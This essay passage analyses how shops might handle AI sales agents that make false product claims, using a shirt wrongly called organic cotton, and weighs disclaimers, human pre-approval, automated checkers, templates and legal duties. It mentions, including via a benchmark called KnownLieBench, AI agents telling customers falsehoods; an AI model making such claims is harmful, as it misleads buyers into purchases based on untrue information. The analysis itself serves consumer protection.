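Disclosing that a seller is a bot probably reduces sales much less today. The effect was already weaker among customers who had used AI before, and someone who opens a shop's chat window has chosen to use it, unlike someone who answers a sales call. Identifying the bot later in the call also reduced the loss of sales, but a shop can't delay disclosure under the EU rule.

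### Whether warnings help people catch wrong answers

A general warning helps only if it leads the customer to doubt the answer, check it, find the truth and act on it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, call these steps skepticism, verification and reliance. They list 18 studies, most of which measured reliance but not the earlier steps.

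The general warning had the weakest and most mixed results. In one study, medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no warning. In another, information about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of the false statements they read. So customers who know that AI makes mistakes may still believe a false claim about a product.

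*The Transparency Trap* (2026) also found disclaimers ineffective, but it had only 52 respondents, most of them young and highly educated. Respondents rated their own trust, and the researchers didn't check whether respondents had read the disclaimers. The study is too small to support the claim in its title that disclaimers create overconfidence.

In a larger study from August 2026, a team led by Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest surveyed 590 consumers in 15 European countries (Nordqvist, 2026, *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*). Each read a scenario in which an AI shopping assistant gave either an accurate or a hallucinated recommendation, and some also saw a message about the system's transparency. The hallucination raised the average score for violated expectations from 2.18 to 4.48, and the message didn't significantly reduce that effect.

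This result is limited evidence about warnings. The participants who read the hallucinated recommendation reported disappointment, so they had apparently noticed that something was wrong with it. The study therefore tested whether a message softens people's reaction to an error. It did not test whether a message helps them find one. The participants were also volunteers recruited online, and they reported only what they intended to do.

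Some messages change how much people rely on wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared its answers in advance so they could add or remove explanations and sources. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, while explanations made them rely more on both.

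If the agent explains its false claim about the shirt by adding that organic cotton is soft and grown without synthetic pesticides, the claim becomes more convincing. If it instead shows the catalog line "60% polyester, 40% cotton" next to its answer, the customer can see the contradiction immediately.

Sofia Spatharioti and colleagues ran the experiment closest to shopping. People compared cars using either an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. Those with the AI tool were more satisfied, but they made worse choices when it gave them wrong information. A shop that judged its agent by customer satisfaction would have missed this problem. In a second experiment, the researchers color-coded the parts of the answer that were more likely to be wrong, and people caught more errors.

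Blanchard and colleagues also describe a study in which people caught more errors after learning where an AI system tends to fail. The shirt shop could display a similar warning, such as "Our assistant is often wrong about how cotton was grown", but few shops would want to. Hardly any evidence comes from real customers using a company's own agent, and a familiar brand name might make them less careful than the people in these experiments.

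### Who does the checking

A general warning costs the shop almost nothing and doesn't change the error rate. The shirt shop's agent would still give 2,000 false answers a month, and customers would have to find them.

If a customer takes one minute to check an answer, checking all 100,000 would take about 1,667 hours a month. Since one answer in 50 is false, customers would spend 50 minutes checking for every error they found. If an undetected error costs a customer $10, checking saves them $12 an hour. Customers who value their time at more than $12 an hour are right to ignore the warning.

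The shop could check the answers far more cheaply than its customers could. In the earlier example, a check that cost the shop $5,000 a month stopped 90% of the errors. The customers' time, at $12 an hour, would cost $20,000. The $20,000 assumes that a customer can find the right answer in a minute, which is often impossible for a claim about organic cotton.

A warning that made customers disregard every answer wouldn't be much better, because nearly all the answers are true.

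A shop has little reason to do more than give a warning if it thinks the warning will protect it. The warning usually won't, because a general disclaimer doesn't normally make up for a specific false claim. But the warning may still discourage complaints, since customers who think they were warned may blame themselves.

A specific notice makes customers' checking much more efficient. Suppose the shop's software flags 5,000 answers a month as unconfirmed, and 1,500 of those are false. Customers who check only the flagged answers will find an error about once in every three checks. The remaining 500 false answers would have no flag, and customers might trust them more because of that. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that putting warning labels on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without labels. Some extra trust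 would be justified here, because only about 0.5% of the unflagged answers would be false.

### The case for disclosure

The best argument for an AI notice is that some customers have much more to lose than others. Someone with a latex allergy who knows they are talking to a machine can ask for an employee before buying a shirt with an elastic waistband, but they have no reason to ask if they think they are already talking to an employee. The notice helps such a customer only if the shop has an employee available, which most of the notice laws don't require.

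An AI notice may also make customers more alert. In KnownLieBench, simulated customers who started out distrustful caught more than twice the share of the agents' lies that trusting ones did. But it isn't clear that an AI notice makes people distrustful. Customers in Luo's experiment thought less of a bot once they knew it was one, while the court in Hamm assumed that many people trust computers more than humans. Neither is a reliable guide to customers in 2026, because Luo's experiment is seven years old and the court had no survey to support its assumption.

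Disclosure can help regulators too. A customer who knows that an answer came from AI can say so in a complaint. The regulator can then ask the shop for its chat logs and put the same question to the agent to see whether it repeats the error. The software-readable marks on AI-written text could also help authorities and consumer groups find listings to inspect. The marks don't show which listings are false, so someone would still have to compare the listings with the products.

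These benefits are modest. A law can provide them by requiring an AI notice and still hold the shop responsible for what the agent says.

### Three messages for the shirt buyer

Suppose a customer asks about a shirt, "This is organic cotton, right?" and the agent replies, "Yes, 100% organic cotton." The customer can't check that by looking at the shirt.

If the shop discloses only that an AI is answering, the customer still doesn't know what the fabric is made of. They could ask for an employee, who would see within seconds that the catalog lists polyester. Most people probably wouldn't ask, because they would expect a shop's own system to have that information.

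A general warning might work by prompting a careful customer to open the product page, which lists 60% polyester. But the record for the shop's other shirt says only "100% cotton", so the customer couldn't use it to check whether the shirt is organic. The collar label wouldn't help either, and an employee could settle the question only if the shop had a certificate or could get one from the manufacturer.

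A specific notice works for both shirts without requiring the customer to check anything. The agent would show the fiber line for the blend and, for the other shirt, say that the shop has no record of how the cotton was grown. The customer could then decide whether to pay more for a shirt with a certificate.

But the shop can give that notice reliably only if its software compares the agent's draft with the catalog before sending it. If the software finds nothing to support "organic", the shop can remove the word instead of giving the notice.

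## Checking claims before customers see them

The shirt shop has to check every draft answer to remove an unsupported "organic" claim before the customer reads it. People in some industries have done similar work for decades.

### Advance approval by people

Clearcast checks British television and video-on-demand commercials against the broadcast advertising code before they run. It clears tens of thousands a year, according to the ASA's *Clearcast the clearance body for TV ads in the UK*. The advertiser submits a script, and a Clearcast employee marks the claims that need evidence (Clearcast's *In-Depth Guide to Ad Clearance*). Clearcast gives its first feedback within three working days, but it may have to send scientific or technical claims to a consultant, which takes longer (Clearcast's *Ad clearance process FAQs*). Approval takes two to three weeks on average, according to Clearcast's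 *Clearance FAQs*. The Canadian equivalent, Ad Standards, is faster, and its regular service takes two business days (Ad Standards' *The Check Mark*).

These times are reasonable for a commercial that will run for months, but far too long for a chat. If checking each of the shirt shop's 100,000 monthly answers took only five minutes, the shop would need about 52 full-time checkers.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, requires a licensed supervisor at the firm to approve a "retail communication" before use. FINRA's Rule 2210 defines this as a written message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. A message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence", which the firm can review after sending.

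FINRA advised in 2024 that a chatbot's messages can be either correspondence or retail communications, depending on their content and how many people receive them. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* interprets this to mean that a single conversation is probably correspondence, while a standard reply that reaches more than 25 investors a month is probably a retail communication. Under that approach, the shirt shop's "100% organic cotton" claim would need advance approval once the agent had repeated it often enough. But the shop couldn't predict which sentences its agent would repeat.

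FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes dropping the requirement and letting each firm decide which retail communications need approval before use, based on risks such as the product's complexity and the firm's past problems. Firms would remain responsible for everything they send and would have to keep evidence of their supervision. One reason for the proposal is the speed and volume of AI-generated messages. Comments closed on September 11, and the current rule still seemed to apply in early December.

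The notice also contains some of the best evidence on how well human approval works. Brokers must file certain communications with FINRA, and a supervisor must approve each one first. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA staff found faults in 10% of the 172,898 communications that firms filed after first use. They found faults in 24% of the 4,501 filed before use, mainly because new firms' filings were faulty 69% of the time. Excluding new firms, the rate was about 6%.

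So trained supervisors who knew that a regulator would read the material still approved a good deal of faulty material. A fault can be a missing disclosure or an unbalanced presentation, so these rates don't measure false statements. They also don't show how many more faults there would have been without a supervisor, and no study seems to have made that comparison for either FINRA or Clearcast.

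### The EU's abandoned plan to verify green claims

The Green Claims Directive, which the European Commission proposed in March 2023, would have required an independent, accredited body to verify many environmental claims before a business published them. If a claim passed, the business would have received a certificate valid throughout the EU. The shirt shop's agent could then have repeated a certified claim but couldn't have composed a new one.

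In June 2025, the Commission first announced that it would withdraw the proposal (Fortuna, 2025, *Commission moves to withdraw greenwashing proposal in another blow to Green Deal*). A major dispute at the time was whether the rules should cover the smallest businesses, which the original proposal had largely exempted. For more than a year after that, no one acted on the proposal.

On November 4, 2026, the European Commission proposed withdrawing initiatives that had not won enough support from governments and the European Parliament (*Commission work programme 2027*, 2026). Bonini (2026) reported in *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* that there were 18 of them. WKÖ (2026), the Austrian chamber of commerce, reported with relief that the Green Claims proposal was among them.

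WKÖ, the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber, objected to the cost and delay of outside verification and to the full life-cycle analysis that some green claims would have needed. It predicted that businesses would stop making such claims or take products off the market. WKÖ represents the businesses that would have paid for verification, but its objection is reasonable. The EU still bans unexplained green claims, so withdrawing the verification proposal removes only the advance check.

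### How an automated check works

Only software can check a chat answer in the second or two before the customer expects it. Suppose the agent has drafted "Yes! This shirt is 100% organic cotton, it's sustainable, and it costs $40." A check could work as follows:

1. **Approved record.** The shop has already approved a record for the shirt, with a source for each entry. It gives the fabric as 60% polyester and 40% cotton and the price as $40, and it lists no organic certificate.
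2. **Retrieval.** The software fetches that record by the product number of the page the customer is viewing. This is safer than another text search, which could return a similar shirt.
3. **Splitting.** A language model divides the draft into single claims: the shirt is all cotton, the cotton is organic, the shirt is sustainable, and it costs $40.
4. **Comparison.** The software labels each claim as supported, contradicted or missing from the record. The price is supported. The record contradicts "all cotton" and contains nothing to support "organic" or "sustainable".
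5. **Decision.** The software releases the answer, rewrites it, refuses to answer or hands the conversation to an employee. Here it could send "This shirt is 60% polyester and 40% cotton, and it costs $40."

The third step, splitting a reply into claims, is difficult. A reply such as "Yes, great choice!" contains no checkable claim unless the software reads it together with the customer's question. Splitting can also remove a qualification, turning "the cotton in the collar is organic" into the broader claim "the cotton is organic".

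In the fourth step, ordinary code can compare the numbers, as in Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's simulated store. Vaguer claims need a language model, which can be wrong.

### Filling in templates

A shop can avoid much of this work by not letting the model write factual sentences. The model reads the question and picks a template, such as "This shirt is [fiber line]." Code then fills in the blank from the approved record. If the record has no organic certificate, the template for that question reads "We have no record that this cotton is organic."

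| | Free text, then a check | Templates with verified fields |
|---|---|---|
| Invented attributes | Possible if the checker misses them | Almost impossible within the template |
| Unusual questions | The agent can attempt an answer | The agent often has no suitable template |
| Wrong product | Possible | Possible |
| Advance approval by a person | Impractical for each answer | Practical, because an employee approves each template once |

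The last row matters most for a shop that wants human approval. An employee who spent five minutes on each of 200 templates would finish in about 17 hours, and those templates might cover most questions about fabric, size, price and returns.

FINRA already has a similar rule for brokers. If a firm has filed a template, it doesn't have to file later versions that only update the statistics or other non-narrative information. For example, a mutual fund's fact sheet can show the latest returns every quarter without a new filing.

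Templates make conversation stiff and don't prevent every error. If a customer asks "Will this make me sweat?" and the model picks the template about washing instructions, the reply will be true but won't answer the question. Many shops would probably do best to use templates for fabric, price, origin and refund terms, and free text for everything else. The free text still needs to be checked, because the model could add a false claim next to a correct template.

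### How accurate automated checkers are

There is little published evidence on how well checkers work on real retail answers. The closest comes from RAGTruth, a collection of AI-written texts that Cheng Niu and colleagues published in 2024. In one part, six language models described local businesses from structured Yelp records, which included details such as opening hours and outdoor seating. Human annotators then marked the details that the records didn't support. The models' task was quite similar to describing a shirt from its catalog entry.

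In February 2025, Ádám Kovács and Gábor Recski published test results for LettuceDetect, a small open checker they had trained on other texts from the same collection. It reads the record, request and answer together and marks unsupported words, so it doesn't need the splitting step. It flagged 86.7% of the business descriptions that contained an unsupported detail, and about 90% of its flags were correct.

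The second figure is less impressive than it seems, because 579 of the 900 descriptions contained an error. LettuceDetect wrongly flagged about 53 of the other 321, or 16.5%. In another part of the collection, where models answered questions from passages of text, it caught 75% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged about 8.4% of the correct ones.

These texts came from models released in 2023 or earlier. A leading model from 2026 would probably make a better checker, but a newer agent's errors may also be subtler. *FaithBench*, published in 2025 by Forrest Bao and colleagues, tested checkers on subtle errors, using AI-written summaries on which existing checkers disagreed. Even the best checkers were right only about half the time. Because these cases were deliberately difficult, a shop should see better results overall.

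Companies that sell checking tools report higher figures. In August 2025, Amazon released Automated Reasoning checks, which translate an answer into formal logic and test it against a company's written rules. Amazon advertised "up to 99%" verification accuracy. This method is better suited to checking claims about refund terms than claims about whether a shirt is comfortable.

A single accuracy figure isn't very useful to the shirt shop. Since 98% of its agent's answers are true, a checker that approved every answer would be 98% accurate but catch no false ones. The shop should ask the supplier what share of false answers the checker catches and what share of true answers it stops.

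### The shirt shop's 6,700 stopped answers

Suppose the shirt shop's checker catches 90% of false answers and wrongly stops 5% of true ones. Each month, it stops 1,800 of the 2,000 false answers, and the other 200 reach customers. It also stops 4,900 of the 98,000 true answers, so about 73% of its 6,700 stops are mistakes.

The checker still cuts the share of released answers that are false from 2% to about 0.2%. Most of the answers it stops are true, because there are 49 true answers for every false one and even a low rate of false alarms stops many of them. The table compares it with other checkers.

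| Checker | False answers released | True answers stopped | Mistaken share of stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly stops 5% | 200 | 4,900 | 73% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly stops 5% | 20 | 4,900 | 71% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly stops 1% | 200 | 980 | 35% |
| LettuceDetect's rates for business descriptions | 266 | about 16,200 | 90% |
| LettuceDetect's rates for answers to questions | 500 | about 8,200 | 85% |

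The last two rows are only illustrations, since LettuceDetect's rates on the shop's own answers could be quite different.

Catching more errors barely changes the last column, while reducing false alarms changes it a lot. If the agent made fewer false claims, a larger share of the checker's stops would be mistaken. With only 0.2% of the agent's answers false, that share would be about 97% for the first checker.

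The shop could require two checkers to agree before it stopped an answer. If each had the first checker's error rates and they made mistakes independently, they would stop only 245 true answers, but 380 false ones would get through instead of 200. But two language models often misread the same sentence in the same way, so they would stop more true answers than this estimate.

How the shop handles a stopped answer matters at least as much as how many answers it stops. If an employee spent two minutes on each one, the 6,700 stops would take about 223 hours a month, and customers would have to wait. At $20 an hour, the reviews would cost almost $4,500, nearly as much as the $5,000 check in the earlier example.

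If the software refused to answer instead, it would withhold correct answers from 4,900 customers a month. The check in the earlier example prevented $18,000 of harm and cost $5,000, for a net benefit of $13,000. That benefit would disappear if each mistaken refusal cost the customer and the shop a combined total of more than about $2.65, for instance through a lost sale.

When a check flags a draft answer about fabric, the least disruptive response is to replace the draft with the catalog's fiber line. If the draft said "It's a cotton blend, mostly polyester" and was correct, the customer gets "60% polyester, 40% cotton" instead and loses almost nothing. This doesn't work for questions the catalog record can't answer.

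The shop also has to find out how many errors its checker misses. Sampling released answers is inefficient, because a sample of 500 would contain only about one false answer. The shop can more easily give the checker 500 drafts it knows are false and count how many are stopped. These drafts should resemble the agent's real mistakes, since a checker that catches an obvious error like "this shirt is made of steel" may still miss a false claim that the shirt is organic.

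### Errors that a check can't find

If the manufacturer has mislabeled the fabric, a checker will approve the false claim and block the true one. Inspectors have found plenty of wrong fiber labels, so this could be common. The same happens if the agent's search fetches the record for the wrong shirt and the checker reuses that record, because the answer matches the record but describes a different product.

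Literally true answers can also mislead. For example, an agent might praise the breathable cotton in a cotton-polyester shirt to a customer who wants to avoid polyester. A checker that compares each claim separately with the product record would pass this answer, because the shirt does contain cotton.

Human reviewers have trouble with omissions too. In 2023 the ASA ruled that Shell ads, including a television commercial, were misleading because they promoted the company's cleaner energy products without saying how much of its business was still oil and gas. Clearcast approves television ads before they air, but its review evidently doesn't prevent every such omission.

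The shop can prevent the omissions it anticipates, for instance by having its software add the full fiber line whenever an answer mentions a fiber. It could also have a second model read the whole conversation and identify anything the customer would now wrongly believe. This check is closer to the legal test for deception than matching claims with a record, but it is much more subjective and would probably cause more false alarms.

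### Digital product passports

The EU is planning a better source of product records, called the digital product passport. This is a set of structured data about a product that anyone with the right access can open through a code, such as a QR code on the label. The Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation, in force since July 2024, provides the framework, but separate rules for each type of product specify what information the passport must contain.

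Software could read a clothing passport directly, so nobody at the shirt shop would have to retype the fiber content into a catalog. The passport would identify a particular model, batch or item, which could help when a manufacturer changes the fabric but keeps the product name. The shop could also trace a claim to the company that made it.

But if a manufacturer enters "100% cotton" for a blend, the passport will spread the mistake to more shops. Authorities could find some false entries through laboratory tests, as they do now with labels. An organic claim would still depend on certificates from the farm onward, and the clothing rules may not require that information.

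The Commission's 2025 working plan scheduled the clothing rules for 2027. Businesses normally get at least 18 months to prepare after such rules take effect, so compulsory passports for shirts are unlikely before late 2028. Until then, a shop could get much of the same benefit by asking its manufacturers for specifications and certificates in a standard format.

### A legal duty to check

A law could require a shop to check its agent's claims in several ways. The strictest would be to have an outside body approve the claims, as in the Green Claims proposal. An outside body can't approve individual chat answers, but it could approve templates or standard claims. The EU already has such a system for food. A company can't advertise a food's health benefit unless the claim is on the EU's list of permitted claims, and any company can use a claim on the general list if it meets the claim's conditions.

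A lighter duty would require the shop to run its own check and keep the results. FINRA's proposal is a useful model, because firms would decide which messages need advance approval but would have to justify and document their procedures. The shirt shop might check every answer about fabric, allergies or refunds in advance and check only a sample of its answers about colors. The disadvantage is that the shop can't be sure how much checking is enough. *Matt Collins comment regulatory notice 26-14* supports the flexibility but asks FINRA for more guidance on how firms should carry out and document risk-based supervision.

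If the law does not require shops to check their agents' claims, each shop can decide how to check them, or not check them at all. This avoids wasted effort in shops whose agents only answer harmless questions, but it also leaves the choice with a business that may lose very little when its agent is wrong. A shop could buy a weak checker and advertise its answers as "verified", which might mislead customers more than having no checker.

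A compulsory check would be hardest on small sellers because much of its cost doesn't depend on the number of answers. Suppose a tiny shop's agent gives 500 answers a month and 2% are false. At the earlier figure of $10 an error, those ten errors cause $100 of harm, so a checker that cost $200 a month would be wasteful even if it caught them all. Exempting small shops would solve that problem but leave their customers unprotected. Placing the duty on the supplier makes more sense for ready-made agents, since one supplier could build a check for thousands of shops. Each shop would still have to provide accurate records.

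Free speech is another objection, especially in the United States. The First Amendment protects truthful advertising less strongly than political speech and doesn't protect misleading advertising at all. Under *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980), a restriction on truthful advertising must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Courts are usually very suspicious of rules that require official permission before someone speaks, but the Supreme Court suggested in the same case that this suspicion may not apply to advertising.

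*Pearson v. Shalala* (1999) shows how a court might treat advance approval of product claims. The Food and Drug Administration had refused to authorize four health claims for dietary supplements because it considered the evidence too weak. A federal appeals court held that the agency couldn't reject claims that were only potentially misleading without first considering whether a disclaimer would be enough.

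A shop could use that reasoning against a law that forced it to block every answer its checker flagged. In the example, the law would suppress 4,900 true answers a month to stop 1,800 false ones, which is hard to call no more extensive than necessary. The government would have a much stronger case for a law that let the shop replace a flagged answer with the approved record, because the customer would still get accurate information. A law that only required a shop to have evidence for its agent's factual claims would be easier still to defend, since American advertisers already have to do that.
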